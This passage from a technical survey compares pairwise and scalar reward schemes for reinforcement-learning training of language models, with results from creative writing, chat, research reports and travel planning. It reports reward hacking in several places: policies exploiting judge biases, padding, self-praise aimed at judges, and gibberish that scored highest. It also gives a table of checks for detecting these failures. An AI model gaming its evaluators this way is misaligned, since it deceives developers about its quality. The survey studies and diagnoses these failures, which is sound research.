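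Multiplying the reward by a penalty factor lowers it most for answers that win. If a flag halves the reward, an answer the judge strongly favors drops from 1 to 0.5, while one it strongly disfavors stays at 0. But if all eight answers in a group have the same flaw, halving every reward leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. The penalty therefore works only while some answers lack the flaw. After that, the developer has to return to an earlier checkpoint or retrain the model on examples without the flaw.

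Reflection doesn't report testing each change separately, so the relative importance of the judges, anchors and penalties is unclear. Fine-tuning the starting model on more concise reasoning didn't change its initial rating, but the rating then rose much faster under the same recipe.

### Forecasting which flaws will spread

Because a flaw is easiest to remove while it is rare, it helps to know in advance which ones will spread. Reflection forecasts this from a few dozen groups scored before training. If a behavior appears in a share $\pi$ of responses, its log-odds $L = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$ change at roughly the rate

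$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here $g$ is the reward gap between responses with and without the behavior, in units of the group's standard deviation, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant fitted once on a completed run. For the same $g$, the log-odds change about five times as fast when half the responses show the behavior as when 5% do. A flaw can therefore stay hard to notice for a long time and then spread quickly.

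A related equation with the same constant predicted how much each part of the reward would rise during training. Across 318 training runs, the correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. Reflection used these predictions to design filters and reward changes that reduced rigid templates and unnecessary formatting.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a simpler way to forecast which flaw a policy would exploit first on mathematics problems. They multiplied how often the starting policy produced each type of flawed answer by how often the judge accepted it as correct. In all 12 of their main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest product. It first exploited the flaw that the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. The researchers had taught the starting policies these flaws because they were otherwise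 too rare to study.

For a judge that compares answers, a developer could replace the acceptance rate with how much adding the flaw to an ordinary answer raises its win rate, though Lyu and colleagues didn't test this. Their forecast also covers only the first flaw. In several runs, a flaw that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first one, so the developer needs to repeat the audit during training. The audit also checks only for flaws that someone has thought of, so it would probably have missed the invented requirements in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

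### Loss of variety

A policy can also improve on every measure of quality while its answers become more alike. In one of Raychev and colleagues' best runs with a four-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories opened with the same line when the gold rating peaked. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect that hundreds of others share the same opening, so the reward doesn't discourage the repetition.

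*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* adds a reward for variety. Its method, PPR-GDE, converts each response into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and measures how far it lies from the average of a subgroup. The most distant response gets a bonus of 1, the closest gets 0, and the others fall in between. A weight sets how much the bonus counts relative to the pairwise reward.

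The researchers trained small models to play characters. To measure variety, they grouped responses with similar meanings and counted the groups. The table shows the results for a three-billion-parameter model, along with two quality scores.

| Training | Clusters | Staying in character | General response quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.28 | 4.04 | 3.11 |
| GRPO with scalar rewards | 1.98 | 4.88 | 2.51 |
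| Pairwise reward only | 1.84 | 4.97 | 2.81 |
| Pairwise reward and variety bonus | 2.27 | 4.99 | 2.60 |

Switching to comparisons did not preserve variety. The bonus restored about 30% of the clusters that the pairwise reward had removed, but lowered general quality somewhat. With the bonus, the model produced 15% more clusters than with GRPO. The paper's headline figure of 30% applies to bonus weights above 0.8.

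The policy can also exploit a bonus for distance from the average answer, since irrelevant answers are far from the average too. When the researchers replaced the pairwise reward with scalar scores but kept the bonus, the number of clusters rose to 7.67 and the score for staying in character fell to 4.22. The bonus also switches off when the answers are nearly the same distance from the average, so it doesn't help once they have become almost identical. Subtracting the group mean can also distort the bonus, as it can other rewards that depend on the rest of the group.

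### Symptoms and checks

No single measure separates progress from exploitation, but a few checks can narrow down the cause of most warning signs. One check is to compare the judge's order consistency on a fixed set of pairs with its consistency on new pairs. A fixed judge should remain equally consistent on the fixed set, so if consistency falls only on new pairs, the responses have become more alike, either because they are all good or because they all follow one template.

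| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| The policy beats its last checkpoint but not older ones | Cyclic preferences, or chance | Compare it with several saved versions, including the starting model |
| The training judge's ratings rise while a second judge's fall | The policy is exploiting the training judge | Have people compare the two checkpoints blind, and stop or go back if they prefer the older one |
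| Ratings jump suddenly under every judge | Text aimed at judges, or a real advance | Read about 100 answers, remove any text aimed at the judge and compare again |
| Rewards against an anchor stay near the maximum | The anchor is too weak | Try a stronger anchor on a sample of prompts |
| Answers keep getting longer | The judge favors length, or the policy is padding | Recalculate the win rate using only pairs of similar length, and have people mark unnecessary passages |
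| Order consistency falls | The responses have become more alike, or the judge's setup has changed | Judge an old set of pairs again, then measure the variety of new responses |
| Many answers share an opening or structure | Loss of variety | Count repeated first lines and clusters for each prompt, and compare them with the starting model |
| A known flaw becomes more common | The judge prefers answers that contain it | Measure how much it raises the win rate, and penalize it while some answers in each group still lack it |
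| Human raters and the second judge disagree | The judge's calibration is out of date, or both judges share a bias | Collect new human labels on current answers and try a judge from another model family |

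## Results in creative writing

Writing-Zero comes closest to directly testing comparisons against scalar rewards in creative writing. Jia and colleagues started from Qwen3-32B-Base, which had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained one policy, also called Writing-Zero, on the pairwise judge's verdicts using BRPO, which gives each response +1 or −1 by comparing it with a random response from its group. They trained the other on a scalar reward model using GRPO. They then repeated both kinds of training on an in-house model that they had already fine-tuned to reason and follow instructions, and called the comparison-trained version Writing-R1.

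The researchers tested the policies on an in-house set of 211 writing requests from users and on WritingBench, a public benchmark covering six fields from law to literature. A language model scores the WritingBench answers out of ten. To score answers to the in-house requests, the researchers trained a separate scalar reward model on human preferences among earlier answers.

| Starting model | Training reward | In-house test | WritingBench |
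|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Base | Scalar | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Base | Comparisons (Writing-Zero) | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 3.31 | 8.56 |
| Fine-tuned | Scalar | 3.69 | 8.77 |
| Fine-tuned | Comparisons (Writing-R1) | 3.93 | 8.68 |

For both starting models, comparisons did better on the in-house test, while scalar rewards did better on WritingBench. Jia and colleagues consider one scalar-trained policy's WritingBench score of 8.87 inflated, because the policy had begun to produce gibberish and some of its output was largely unreadable. That score was still the highest of any model they tested, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 8.55.

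That explanation applies only to the base model, since the researchers report no gibberish from the fine-tuned model. The scalar version of the fine-tuned model still led on WritingBench, but by only 0.09. Writing-Zero's rise from 6.89 to 8.29 is also weak evidence of improvement, because the benchmark overrates unreadable text. The in-house test has a different weakness, which is that it resembles the company's training requests. Qwen3-32B-Instruct, the publicly released fine-tuned version of the same base model, scored below Writing-Zero on the in-house test (3.32) but above it on WritingBench (8.64).

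### Length and self-explanation

The two policies trained from the base model differed most clearly in how much they wrote about their own work. The scalar-trained policy's responses had a mean length of 1,872, of which 417 (22%) went to explaining or praising the answer. Writing-Zero's responses averaged 1,292, with 58 (4%) for explanation. The fine-tuned model's responses, before any reinforcement learning, averaged 1,251, with 125 (10%) for explanation. With explanations excluded from both, the scalar-trained policy's responses were still 18% longer than Writing-Zero's.

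The judge's instructions may explain part of this. They include a relevance criterion that penalizes unnecessary information, whereas a scalar reward model has no written criteria. If this criterion kept the explanations short, the same judge might also have kept them short when scoring one response at a time.

In one of three published examples from the fine-tuned model, the prompt asked for a message to a friend after a breakup, using food as a metaphor. The scalar-trained policy wrote the message and then analyzed its own metaphors, concluding that they struck the right balance between empathy and boundaries. Writing-R1 wrote only the message. In another example, however, the prompt asked for a farewell card for a cat of 15 years, and both policies added notes on their design choices. Writing-R1 listed five points and the scalar-trained policy listed four.

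### What people preferred

Jia and colleagues also had people compare answers to 166 requests. These comparisons involved Writing-R1, not Writing-Zero.

| Writing-R1 compared with | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model it started from | 47 | 106 | 13 |
| The scalar-trained version | 28 | 120 | 18 |

A sign test leaves out ties and gives the probability that coin flips would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For 47 to 13, that probability is below 0.0001, so people clearly preferred Writing-R1 to its starting model. For 28 to 18, it is about 0.18, which is too high to rule out chance. If people's true preferences match that split, a test would need roughly 600 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold.

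These results also provide a rough check on the in-house evaluator. If the researchers trained it with the Bradley–Terry formula and did not rescale its output, Writing-R1's lead of 0.24 over the scalar-trained version corresponds to a win rate of 56%, and its lead of 0.62 over the starting model corresponds to 65%. In the human comparisons, the win rates were 53% and 60%, counting ties as half a win. On these assumptions, the evaluator overestimated Writing-R1's win rates by only about 3 to 5 percentage points.

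Writing-Zero's lead of 1.01 would correspond to a win rate of 73%, but the paper reports no human comparison to confirm it. Much of that lead may come from the scalar run's collapse into gibberish. A developer watching the output would have stopped that run earlier, so a fairer comparison would use the scalar run's best checkpoint, chosen on separate prompts.

### A less accurate judge and a better policy

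The pairwise judge was less accurate than the scalar model on creative writing pairs (57.5% against 64.7%). It was also less accurate on everyday writing and on the public benchmark RewardBench (87.4% against 92.9%). Yet the in-house evaluator gave higher scores to the policies trained with the pairwise judge.

A judge that is right 57.5% of the time picks the better response 15 percentage points more often than the worse one. For a judge that is right 64.7% of the time, the difference is 29 points. If both made only random errors, the weaker judge would need about four times as many comparisons to give an equally reliable signal. Some other factor must have outweighed the weaker judge's lower accuracy.

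The scalar model's errors may have been easier to exploit. A judge that always rewards self-praise can still do well on a test set where few answers contain it, but a policy can learn to exploit that error. Errors that vary from story to story lower a judge's accuracy without giving the policy a trick to learn. The lengths above fit this explanation. Majority voting barely improved the pairwise judge, but this does not contradict the explanation, because the judge can repeat an error each time it sees the same pair and still favor different features in different pairs.

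The test pairs may also have differed from the pairs in training. *StoryAlign* (2026), which trained reward models for stories, suggests that its model still has trouble picking the best of several similar, high-quality stories written by language models. A policy's group consists of such stories, so accuracy on a mixed test set may be a poor predictor of accuracy within a group.

The algorithms also differed in that GRPO can give a very large advantage to one response with an inflated score, while BRPO's advantages never exceed 1. Jia and colleagues also intended BRPO's filter for lopsided results to protect against references with superficial features that the judge overvalues.

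The experiment can't separate these explanations because four things changed together: the type of judge, the number of responses it read at once, the algorithm, and the amount of training data for the judge, which was about 20 times larger for the scalar model. Two more runs would help. One would train with BRPO but use the scalar model's scores to decide whether each response beats the reference, which would isolate the effect of the algorithm without new judgments. The other would have the generative judge score each response alone and train with GRPO on those scores.

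The 57.5% figure also looks less poor given how hard the task is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on only 53.0% of the same creative pairs and 46.8% of the everyday ones. For *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) had professional screenwriters choose between two continuations of a story for more than 4,000 pairs. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge every pair in both orders and kept those where it agreed with the screenwriters both times. About 1,400 pairs remained, roughly a third, whereas independent coin flips would have left a quarter. The pairwise judge that Li and colleagues trained on this and other data reached 68% accuracy on 500 test pairs, with a margin of error of about four points.

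### ArenaRL's writing benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested ArenaRL on writing as well as agent tasks. For writing, they used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B-Base. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 writing examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on another 10,000, with a group size of 16. Qwen3-Max compared the responses in a seeded bracket for ArenaRL and gave them absolute scores for the GRPO baseline. Language models also scored the final benchmarks.

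| Benchmark | Fine-tuned only | GRPO with absolute scores | ArenaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench, literature and arts | 63.7 | 66.8 | 75.0 |
| WritingBench, average of the other five fields | 69.7 | 70.9 | 78.0 |
| HelloBench, creative continuation of long texts | 82.4 | 83.8 | 91.3 |
| HelloBench, summaries | 63.4 | 64.9 | 73.8 |
| HelloBench, open-ended questions | 78.4 | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| LongBench-Write, very long texts | 85.5 | 87.0 | 93.8 |
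| Mean of all ten scores | 72.2 | 73.6 | 80.3 |

ArenaRL averaged 80.30 across ten scores, against 73.60 for GRPO. Most of these scores have little to do with creative writing, since they cover subjects such as finance, law and education, as well as summaries and factual questions. The literature and continuation scores are the most relevant, and ArenaRL led by about eight points on both. It did not lead on open-ended questions, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the model's limited knowledge.

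The gains are broad, but we can't tell how much of them comes from comparing responses. As in the agent tasks, only ArenaRL's judge read the policy's reasoning as well as the final answer. For writing, 40% of each response's score depended on the understanding of the request, the logic and the number of ideas shown in that reasoning. Rewarding good planning may be a sensible way to improve writing, but a developer could also do that with absolute scores. ArenaRL also made 60 judge calls per group, against 16 for absolute scores.

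Zhang and colleagues checked their model judges against people only on travel plans and research reports, where they found 73.9% agreement. The evidence for writing consists entirely of model scores. Six of the ten scores come from WritingBench, and in Jia and colleagues' test, partly unreadable text received the highest WritingBench score. Later methods also rely on WritingBench, including *MatrixReward*, which scores higher on it than the absolute and pairwise baselines.

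### UniCreative

In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 to write both long stories and short pieces such as greetings and slogans. The policy could first write a plan, which the training code removed before judging. The judge wrote criteria for the prompt and compared each response in a group of six with another picked at random from that group. The response received a reward of 2 for a win and −2 for a loss.

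The full reward also deducted 5 points if a response planned a short piece or failed to plan a long one, and up to 5 more if it was too short for a long task or too long for a short one. The planning rule counted for more than the comparison, since a response that won but broke the rule got −3, while one that lost but followed it got −2.

The table shows scores before and after reinforcement learning. The greetings score is the share of short Chinese greetings rated excellent. The last column gives the model's accuracy in choosing whether to plan or write directly, measured on a separate test.

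| Model size | WritingBench | WritingBench, literature and arts | Greetings | Choosing when to plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 63.1 → 73.7 | 58.1 → 68.5 | 64.2% → 90.0% | 64.7% → 56.8% |
| 4 billion | 71.4 → 77.4 | 64.4 → 72.6 | 74.0% → 91.4% | 69.8% → 89.4% |
| 8 billion | 77.1 → 82.4 | 73.7 → 80.8 | 68.0% → 93.6% | 74.5% → 91.4% |

These gains are large, even though the benchmark is somewhat unreliable. The paper also lists the 8-billion-parameter starting model among the outside models, with a score of 75.6 instead of 77.1, so differences in the test setup can apparently change a score by 1.5 points.

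Wei and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their explanation that greetings improved because the models learned when not to plan. The smallest model's greetings score rose by 26 points even though it became worse at choosing when to plan. Before reinforcement learning, the largest model did much better on greetings with its reasoning mode on (68.0%) than off (43.6%), so deliberation itself was not the problem.

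The results support the whole recipe on tasks close to its training data, but they don't show what the comparisons contributed or whether pairwise rewards work better than absolute ones. Although the paper labels the greetings results an ablation study, they compare each model only with its untrained versions. No run replaced the comparisons with absolute scores or left out the penalties. The researchers also trained the judge partly on preferences from the same greetings dataset that supplied the test, and they built some of the long-form training prompts using WritingBench's method.

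### Literary quality, originality and variety

These benchmarks mostly measure whether a text follows its instructions, stays coherent at length and appeals to a model judge. All of these are part of good writing, and they may be what most needs work early in training. The benchmarks don't measure whether a reader would finish the story, remember it or prefer it to a published one. Jia and colleagues' human comparison is better evidence, but the published examples include a card, a photo caption and a text message. People rated the two trained versions equal on 72% of requests, which may mean that both were good enough for such tasks.

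In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) compared each generated story with a highly rated human story written for the same prompt. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on human stories, then trained it with GRPO, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge. Rewarding the model only for wins raised its win rate but made its stories less varied and less like human writing.

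To measure variety, they had GPT-5.5 label 200 stories on 15 features, including genre, tone, pacing and amount of dialogue. They then measured how evenly the stories were spread over the possible values of each feature, and how far that spread differed from the human one. For example, suppose 40% of human stories are dark, 40% neutral and 20% light, while a model's stories are 80% dark, 10% neutral and 10% light. The distance is half the sum of the differences:

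$$\frac{|0.4-0.8|+|0.4-0.1|+|0.2-0.1|}{2}=0.4$$

This means that 40% of the model's stories would need a different tone to match the human distribution.

To make the stories more like human writing, Damani and colleagues added a discriminator, a second model that learns during training to distinguish human stories from the policy's. It reads a short description of each story, so that it focuses on the narrative rather than quirks of wording. The policy is rewarded only when its story beats the human one, and the reward is the discriminator's estimate of the chance that a person wrote the policy's story. If the policy starts giving every story the same twist, the discriminator learns to recognize the twist and the reward for it falls. This method raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, with GPT-5.5 as an independent judge, and produced more varied and human-like stories than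 training on wins alone.

Matching human writers on broad features is a limited test. A model could match the human mix of genres and tones but still open most of its stories with the same line, as one of Raychev and colleagues' policies did. The test also doesn't measure originality, which depends on what others have already written. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes models from different families settling on the same few ideas with small changes in wording, so a policy's story can differ from everything else in its group and still be one that many other models would write. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on output diversity, cites a related finding that each additional essay by a model adds less variety to a collection than the one before, and that this decline is faster than for essays by people.

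Writing-Zero and ArenaRL report no measure of variety. Wei and colleagues tracked the randomness of the policy's word choices, which fell steadily throughout training. They interpret this as a sign that the policy was maturing, but the same fall could occur if the stories were becoming alike. *Creative Priming* describes a reward that encourages variety directly by multiplying a response's quality by how much it differs from others. Unlike a bonus added for variety, this gives little reward to an irrelevant answer, however unusual. A test of pairwise rewards could measure variety without rewarding it, by collecting many stories per prompt from each policy being compared and counting distinct plots as well as wins.

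## Results in chat, research reports and travel planning

Reflection used comparisons at production scale to teach Beam, its open-weight model, to hold open-ended conversations. It kept absolute verdicts for several other tasks in the same training. For example, a reply to a prompt with many constraints earned 1 if it met all of them and 0 otherwise. On factual questions, the model earned 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. For conversation, where quality is more a matter of degree, the company used the five-level verdicts described earlier, after rejecting absolute scores and preference strengths. It reports no quality scores for models trained with the rejected formats, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

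The finished Beam model was rated about 1,044 in the company's own evaluation, on a scale where GLM 5.2, another open-weight model, has 1,000. That rating corresponds to a predicted win rate of 56.5% against GLM 5.2, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3% of comparisons. The close match is partly luck if the final check was about as large as the company's regular ones, which had a margin of error of about six points.

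Much of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. Better fine-tuning data raised the starting model's predicted win rate against GLM 5.2 from about 24% to 37%, a gain of 100 rating points. Reinforcement learning, followed by merging with a separately trained agent model, added roughly another 135 points.

Reflection's human raters judged answers on nine qualities. A single overall factor explained most of the variation and had a correlation of 0.95 with their overall preferences. Strong cycles, which would prevent one ranking from describing chat preferences, are therefore unlikely to be common in this kind of conversation, at least in pooled human judgments.

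### Sixteen rewards on the same chat prompts

*MatrixReward* compares reward formats more directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 prompts with groups of eight responses, using the same judge and number of training steps for each reward. In their own method, the judge compares every pair of responses separately on each of three to five criteria written for the prompt. The results form a table of win rates, with a row for each response and a column for each criterion.

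In one example, the prompt asked for a poem about a girl who doesn't give the speaker butterflies, because butterflies leave and the speaker's feelings will stay. Here are four of the eight poems:

| Poem | Is an original poem | Expresses the contrast | Poetic craft | Romantic tone | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
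| 1 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The method first works out how much each criterion should count. Criterion $k$ receives a weight proportional to

$$d_k=\sigma_k\sum_{\ell\neq k}(1-\rho_{k\ell})$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the responses' win rates on criterion $k$, after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1, and $\rho_{k\ell}$ is the correlation between criteria $k$ and $\ell$. A criterion counts for more if it separates the responses well and doesn't duplicate the others. The method blends these weights with importance weights fixed in advance.

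It then builds two imaginary responses, one with the best result in the group on every criterion and one with the worst. If $D_i^+$ and $D_i^-$ are a response's weighted distances from the best and the worst, its reward is

$$r_i=\frac{D_i^-}{D_i^++D_i^-}$$

Poem 8 is very close to the imaginary best poem, so its reward is almost 1.

The table below gives the scores after three passes through the data. RRC-SCR uses ordinary round-robin win rates, and Pairwise Rank converts them to ranks. ArenaRL here uses a round-robin with each pair judged in both orders, not the seeded bracket that Zhang and colleagues recommend.

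| Reward | What the judge provides | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatrixReward | Comparisons, one call per criterion | 85.4 | 41.2 | 61.8 | 63.7 | 63.0 |
| MatrixReward, fewer calls | Comparisons, all criteria in one call | 83.5 | 40.9 | 61.1 | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| RRC-SCR | Overall comparisons | 83.6 | 40.0 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 61.8 |
| Pairwise Rank | Overall comparisons | 83.1 | 40.9 | 60.4 | 61.6 | 61.5 |
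| ArenaRL | Paired scores in both orders | 76.0 | 34.8 | 61.9 | 61.7 | 58.6 |
| Tournament-GRPO | Knockout winners | 76.6 | 33.7 | 59.6 | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| MatrixReward formula on absolute scores | A score per criterion | 72.3 | 36.9 | 60.4 | 61.8 | 57.9 |
| SAW (adaptive weights) | A score per criterion | 70.4 | 35.2 | 61.6 | 62.5 | 57.4 |
| DAPO | One overall score | 68.2 | 33.5 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 56.1 |
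| GDPO | A score per criterion | 67.6 | 33.0 | 60.3 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| GRPO | One overall score | 63.9 | 33.1 | 60.2 | 62.0 | 54.8 |
| GOPO (scores converted to ranks) | A score per criterion | 62.6 | 31.5 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 53.5 |
| POW3R (adaptive weights) | Pass or fail per criterion | 64.8 | 33.4 | 57.8 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| Dr. GRPO | One overall score | 66.7 | 28.7 | 58.7 | 57.4 | 52.9 |
| GD²PO (filters conflicting criteria) | A score per criterion | 64.1 | 29.6 | 58.0 | 59.3 | 52.7 |
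| AMRP (adaptive weights) | A score per criterion | 56.2 | 31.7 | 59.8 | 61.1 | 52.2 |

The seventh row separates the effect of comparing from the effect of weighting. It applies MatrixReward's formula to a table of absolute scores instead of comparisons, which lowers the average from 63.0 to 57.9. Comparisons therefore added about five points with the formula unchanged. The formula added much less. It gained 1.8 points over the best ordinary method based on absolute scores and 1.2 points over the plain round-robin.

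Asking about each criterion separately did not help on its own. When the researchers replaced the distance formula with a weighted average of the win rates, the average score was 59.8, two points below the plain round-robin. Using only the fixed importance weights gave 60.2, a surprisingly large drop given that the adaptive weights changed each criterion's share by only about one percentage point in the poem example. Each setting has only one result, so variation between training runs may explain some of these smaller differences.

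GOPO converts absolute scores to ranks, which tests whether discarding the size of the score gaps is enough to get the benefit of comparisons. It did slightly worse than ordinary GRPO. A similar conversion helped in Wang and colleagues' image experiments, but the scores there were strongly biased toward dark pictures.

The advantage of comparisons varied widely across benchmarks. The plain round-robin beat DAPO by 15.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.5 on Arena-Hard v2, but by only 1.4 on WritingBench, and it was slightly behind on WildBench. When the researchers repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 accounted for 93% of the round-robin's total lead over DAPO.

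One possible reason is the format of the benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2 compare a model's answers with another model's, while WritingBench scores each answer alone and WildBench allows both. Similarly, in *Peering Through Preferences*, training on rankings helped when the evaluation also used comparisons. Another possible reason is that the policies trained on comparisons wrote longer answers. Round-robin calls used 2.5 times as many tokens as calls that scored one answer. As in the *RankBuffer* experiments, this is more than a second answer of the same length would explain. The same Qwen model judged answers in training and on all four benchmarks, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's particular preferences.

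### Policies that judge themselves

A developer without a stronger model can have the policy judge its own responses. This can work only if the policy can recognize answers better than those it usually writes. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Curriculum RL* by having a model write several short stories, compare every pair and pick the winner. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to the model's ordinary ones more than half the time, even when the model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an eight-billion-parameter model than for a four-billion-parameter one.

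In SERL, Ou and colleagues trained one model both to answer and to judge. The model writes four responses to each prompt and judges each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order. Each response's reward is its win rate, adjusted for length. Each judgment earns +1 if the chosen response has the higher win rate overall, −1 if it has the lower win rate, and 0 if the win rates are equal. The same update makes good responses and consistent judgments more likely.

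The table gives Qwen3-8B's results on AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the tendency of longer answers to win.

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.4% | 55.1% |
| Full SERL | 59.9% | 69.9% |
| No reward for judgments | 54.5% | 65.5% |
| No reward for responses | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| No swapping of the order | 54.0% | 63.3% |

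Training took a few dozen steps and brought the model close to Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large and had a length-controlled win rate of 62.2%. Most of the length-controlled gain disappeared without the reward for judgments. It also disappeared without swapping the order of the responses, because the judge came to prefer whichever response appeared second.

Rewarding consistency instead of accuracy is risky, however. A judge that always picks the longer response ranks the group with perfect consistency, so all its judgments earn +1. GRPO then gives them all an advantage of zero, so training does not correct the bias. Ou and colleagues' length rule addresses this particular bias. Without the rule, summaries grew from about 600 tokens to more than 1,000 within a few iterations. Even with it, the trained model's summaries were 12% longer than the original model's, and its stories were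 21% longer. GPT-4o preferred the trained model in 62.8% of comparisons on summaries and 61.5% on stories.

Self-Rewarding, one of the rival methods in the paper that also had the model judge itself, used absolute scores and reached a length-controlled win rate of 51.3%, slightly below the untrained model. This result doesn't isolate the effect of using comparisons instead of absolute scores, because Self-Rewarding also used a different training algorithm, and Ou and colleagues removed its usual preliminary fine-tuning to keep out external data.

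Motwani and colleagues instead used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge, so it neither drifts nor improves. They tried to prevent exploitation by starting with one criterion and adding another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones share the rest equally, so with four criteria the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The reward is the weighted average of the win rates on each criterion.

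On HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, Motwani and colleagues report that their method improved on the starting model by 14.6% on the full set and 25.4% on a subset based on physicians' consensus. It also beat training with absolute scores on criteria written for each prompt. For stories, human raters preferred the trained model to the original in 70.5% of comparisons, which is stronger evidence than a model's score. The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, whereas the absolute-score baseline leveled off within a few hundred. Since the main baseline lacked both the comparisons and the changing criteria, either could explain the better results.

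When the judge changes along with the policy, a developer can watch for drift by comparing a sample of its verdicts with those of an outside model. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* did this for coding agents, checking 200 comparisons against Kimi K2.5 every ten training steps. Agreement was moderate, with a macro F1 score of about 0.6 to 0.7 (1 is perfect agreement). Late in training, agreement declined somewhat, although the agents kept improving at their tasks.

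### Research reports, pass by pass

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search the web, read pages and write long reports. Every reward used five to seven criteria that GPT-4o had written for each prompt. They evaluated the reports on Deep Research Bench, which rates readability, instruction following, comprehensiveness and insight. The table gives an overall score that combines the four ratings.

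| Reward | After first pass | After second pass |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 32.1 | – |
| One absolute score, GRPO | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| One absolute score, Dr. GRPO | 36.0 | 37.4 |
| Scores per criterion, GRPO | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Scores per criterion, Dr. GRPO | 37.0 | 37.5 |
| Scores per criterion, GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Round-robin | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Knockout in pairs, 1 repeat | 42.4 | 50.2 |
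| Knockout in pairs, 2 repeats | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Knockout in pairs, 3 repeats | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Knockout in pairs, 4 repeats | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Knockout in pairs, 8 repeats | 47.0 | 53.8 |
| Knockout in fours, 1 repeat | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| Knockout in fours, 2 repeats | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| Knockout in fours, 3 repeats | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| Knockout in fours, 4 repeats | 49.9 | 50.3 |
| Knockout in fours, 8 repeats | 41.2 | 55.1 |

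As described earlier, GDPO caught up with the round-robin late, but after the second pass it was still 4.4 points behind the best tournament, which scored 55.1.

That lead is less impressive because it is for the best of ten tournament settings. Their average after the second pass was 51.8, only 1.1 points above GDPO. The ten scores have a standard deviation of about 3.1. If only chance separated the settings, the best of ten would typically score about 4.8 points above their average. The actual best scored 3.3 points above it.

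Yang and colleagues suggest that knockouts in pairs suit early training, when some reports are clearly bad, and that groups of four suit later training, when the reports are more alike. The averages don't support this, because pairs scored higher after both the first pass (47.8 against 46.5) and the second (52.0 against 51.6). A setting's early result also didn't predict its later one, so choosing a setting from a short trial run would have been no better than picking one at random. The rank correlation between the two passes was −0.27, and the setting that was worst after the first pass was best after the second. A few runs continued to a third pass, where knockouts in pairs scored 51.9 with one repeat and 55.3 with eight.

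The check with an unseen judge, described earlier, supports the tournaments, but it covers only the first pass and narrows the round-robin's early lead over GDPO from 5.6 points to 2.0. Nobody has rescored the second-pass models, so it is unknown whether GDPO would still match the round-robin under a different judge. Yang and colleagues ran the unseen judge three times and got nearly identical scores, with standard deviations of at most 0.1. This shows that the scoring is stable, but testing whether the training is also stable would require repeated training runs.

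One further experiment used a smaller policy with three billion parameters, and another used a different training judge. With the smaller policy, tournaments scored between 45.9 and 48.9 after the second pass, compared with 41.7 for GRPO with per-criterion scores. With the different judge, tournaments scored between 49.3 and 55.8, compared with 47.7 for GRPO. Neither experiment included GDPO or the round-robin, the two strongest competing methods.

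The differences were much smaller on HealthBench-Professional, a benchmark of medical questions. The round-robin scored 51.7 and the tournaments between 51.1 and 52.5, slightly ahead of the best absolute method at 50.6. The untrained model scored 47.3. GDPO was the weakest trained model at 48.2, so its late success on research reports may not carry over to other tasks.

Tournament-GRPO also scored four points lower than the plain round-robin in the MatrixReward experiments. A faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain the gap, because three of the *MatrixReward* researchers had also worked on Tournament-GRPO. Which schedule is better may depend on the task, or the single runs may be too noisy to show a real difference.

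### ArenaRL's travel planners

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base to plan trips using map, flight and train searches. They first fine-tuned it on 2,600 examples, then used reinforcement learning on 1,626 requests. The table gives win rates against a strong commercial model's plans on Open-Travel, the test they also used to compare schedules.

| Request | Fine-tuned only | GRPO, absolute scores | ArenaRL, groups of 8 | ArenaRL, groups of 16 |
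|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route with several stops | 10.6 | 11.0 | 16.9 | 32.1 |
| Places nearby | 29.7 | 26.3 | 69.9 | 66.1 |
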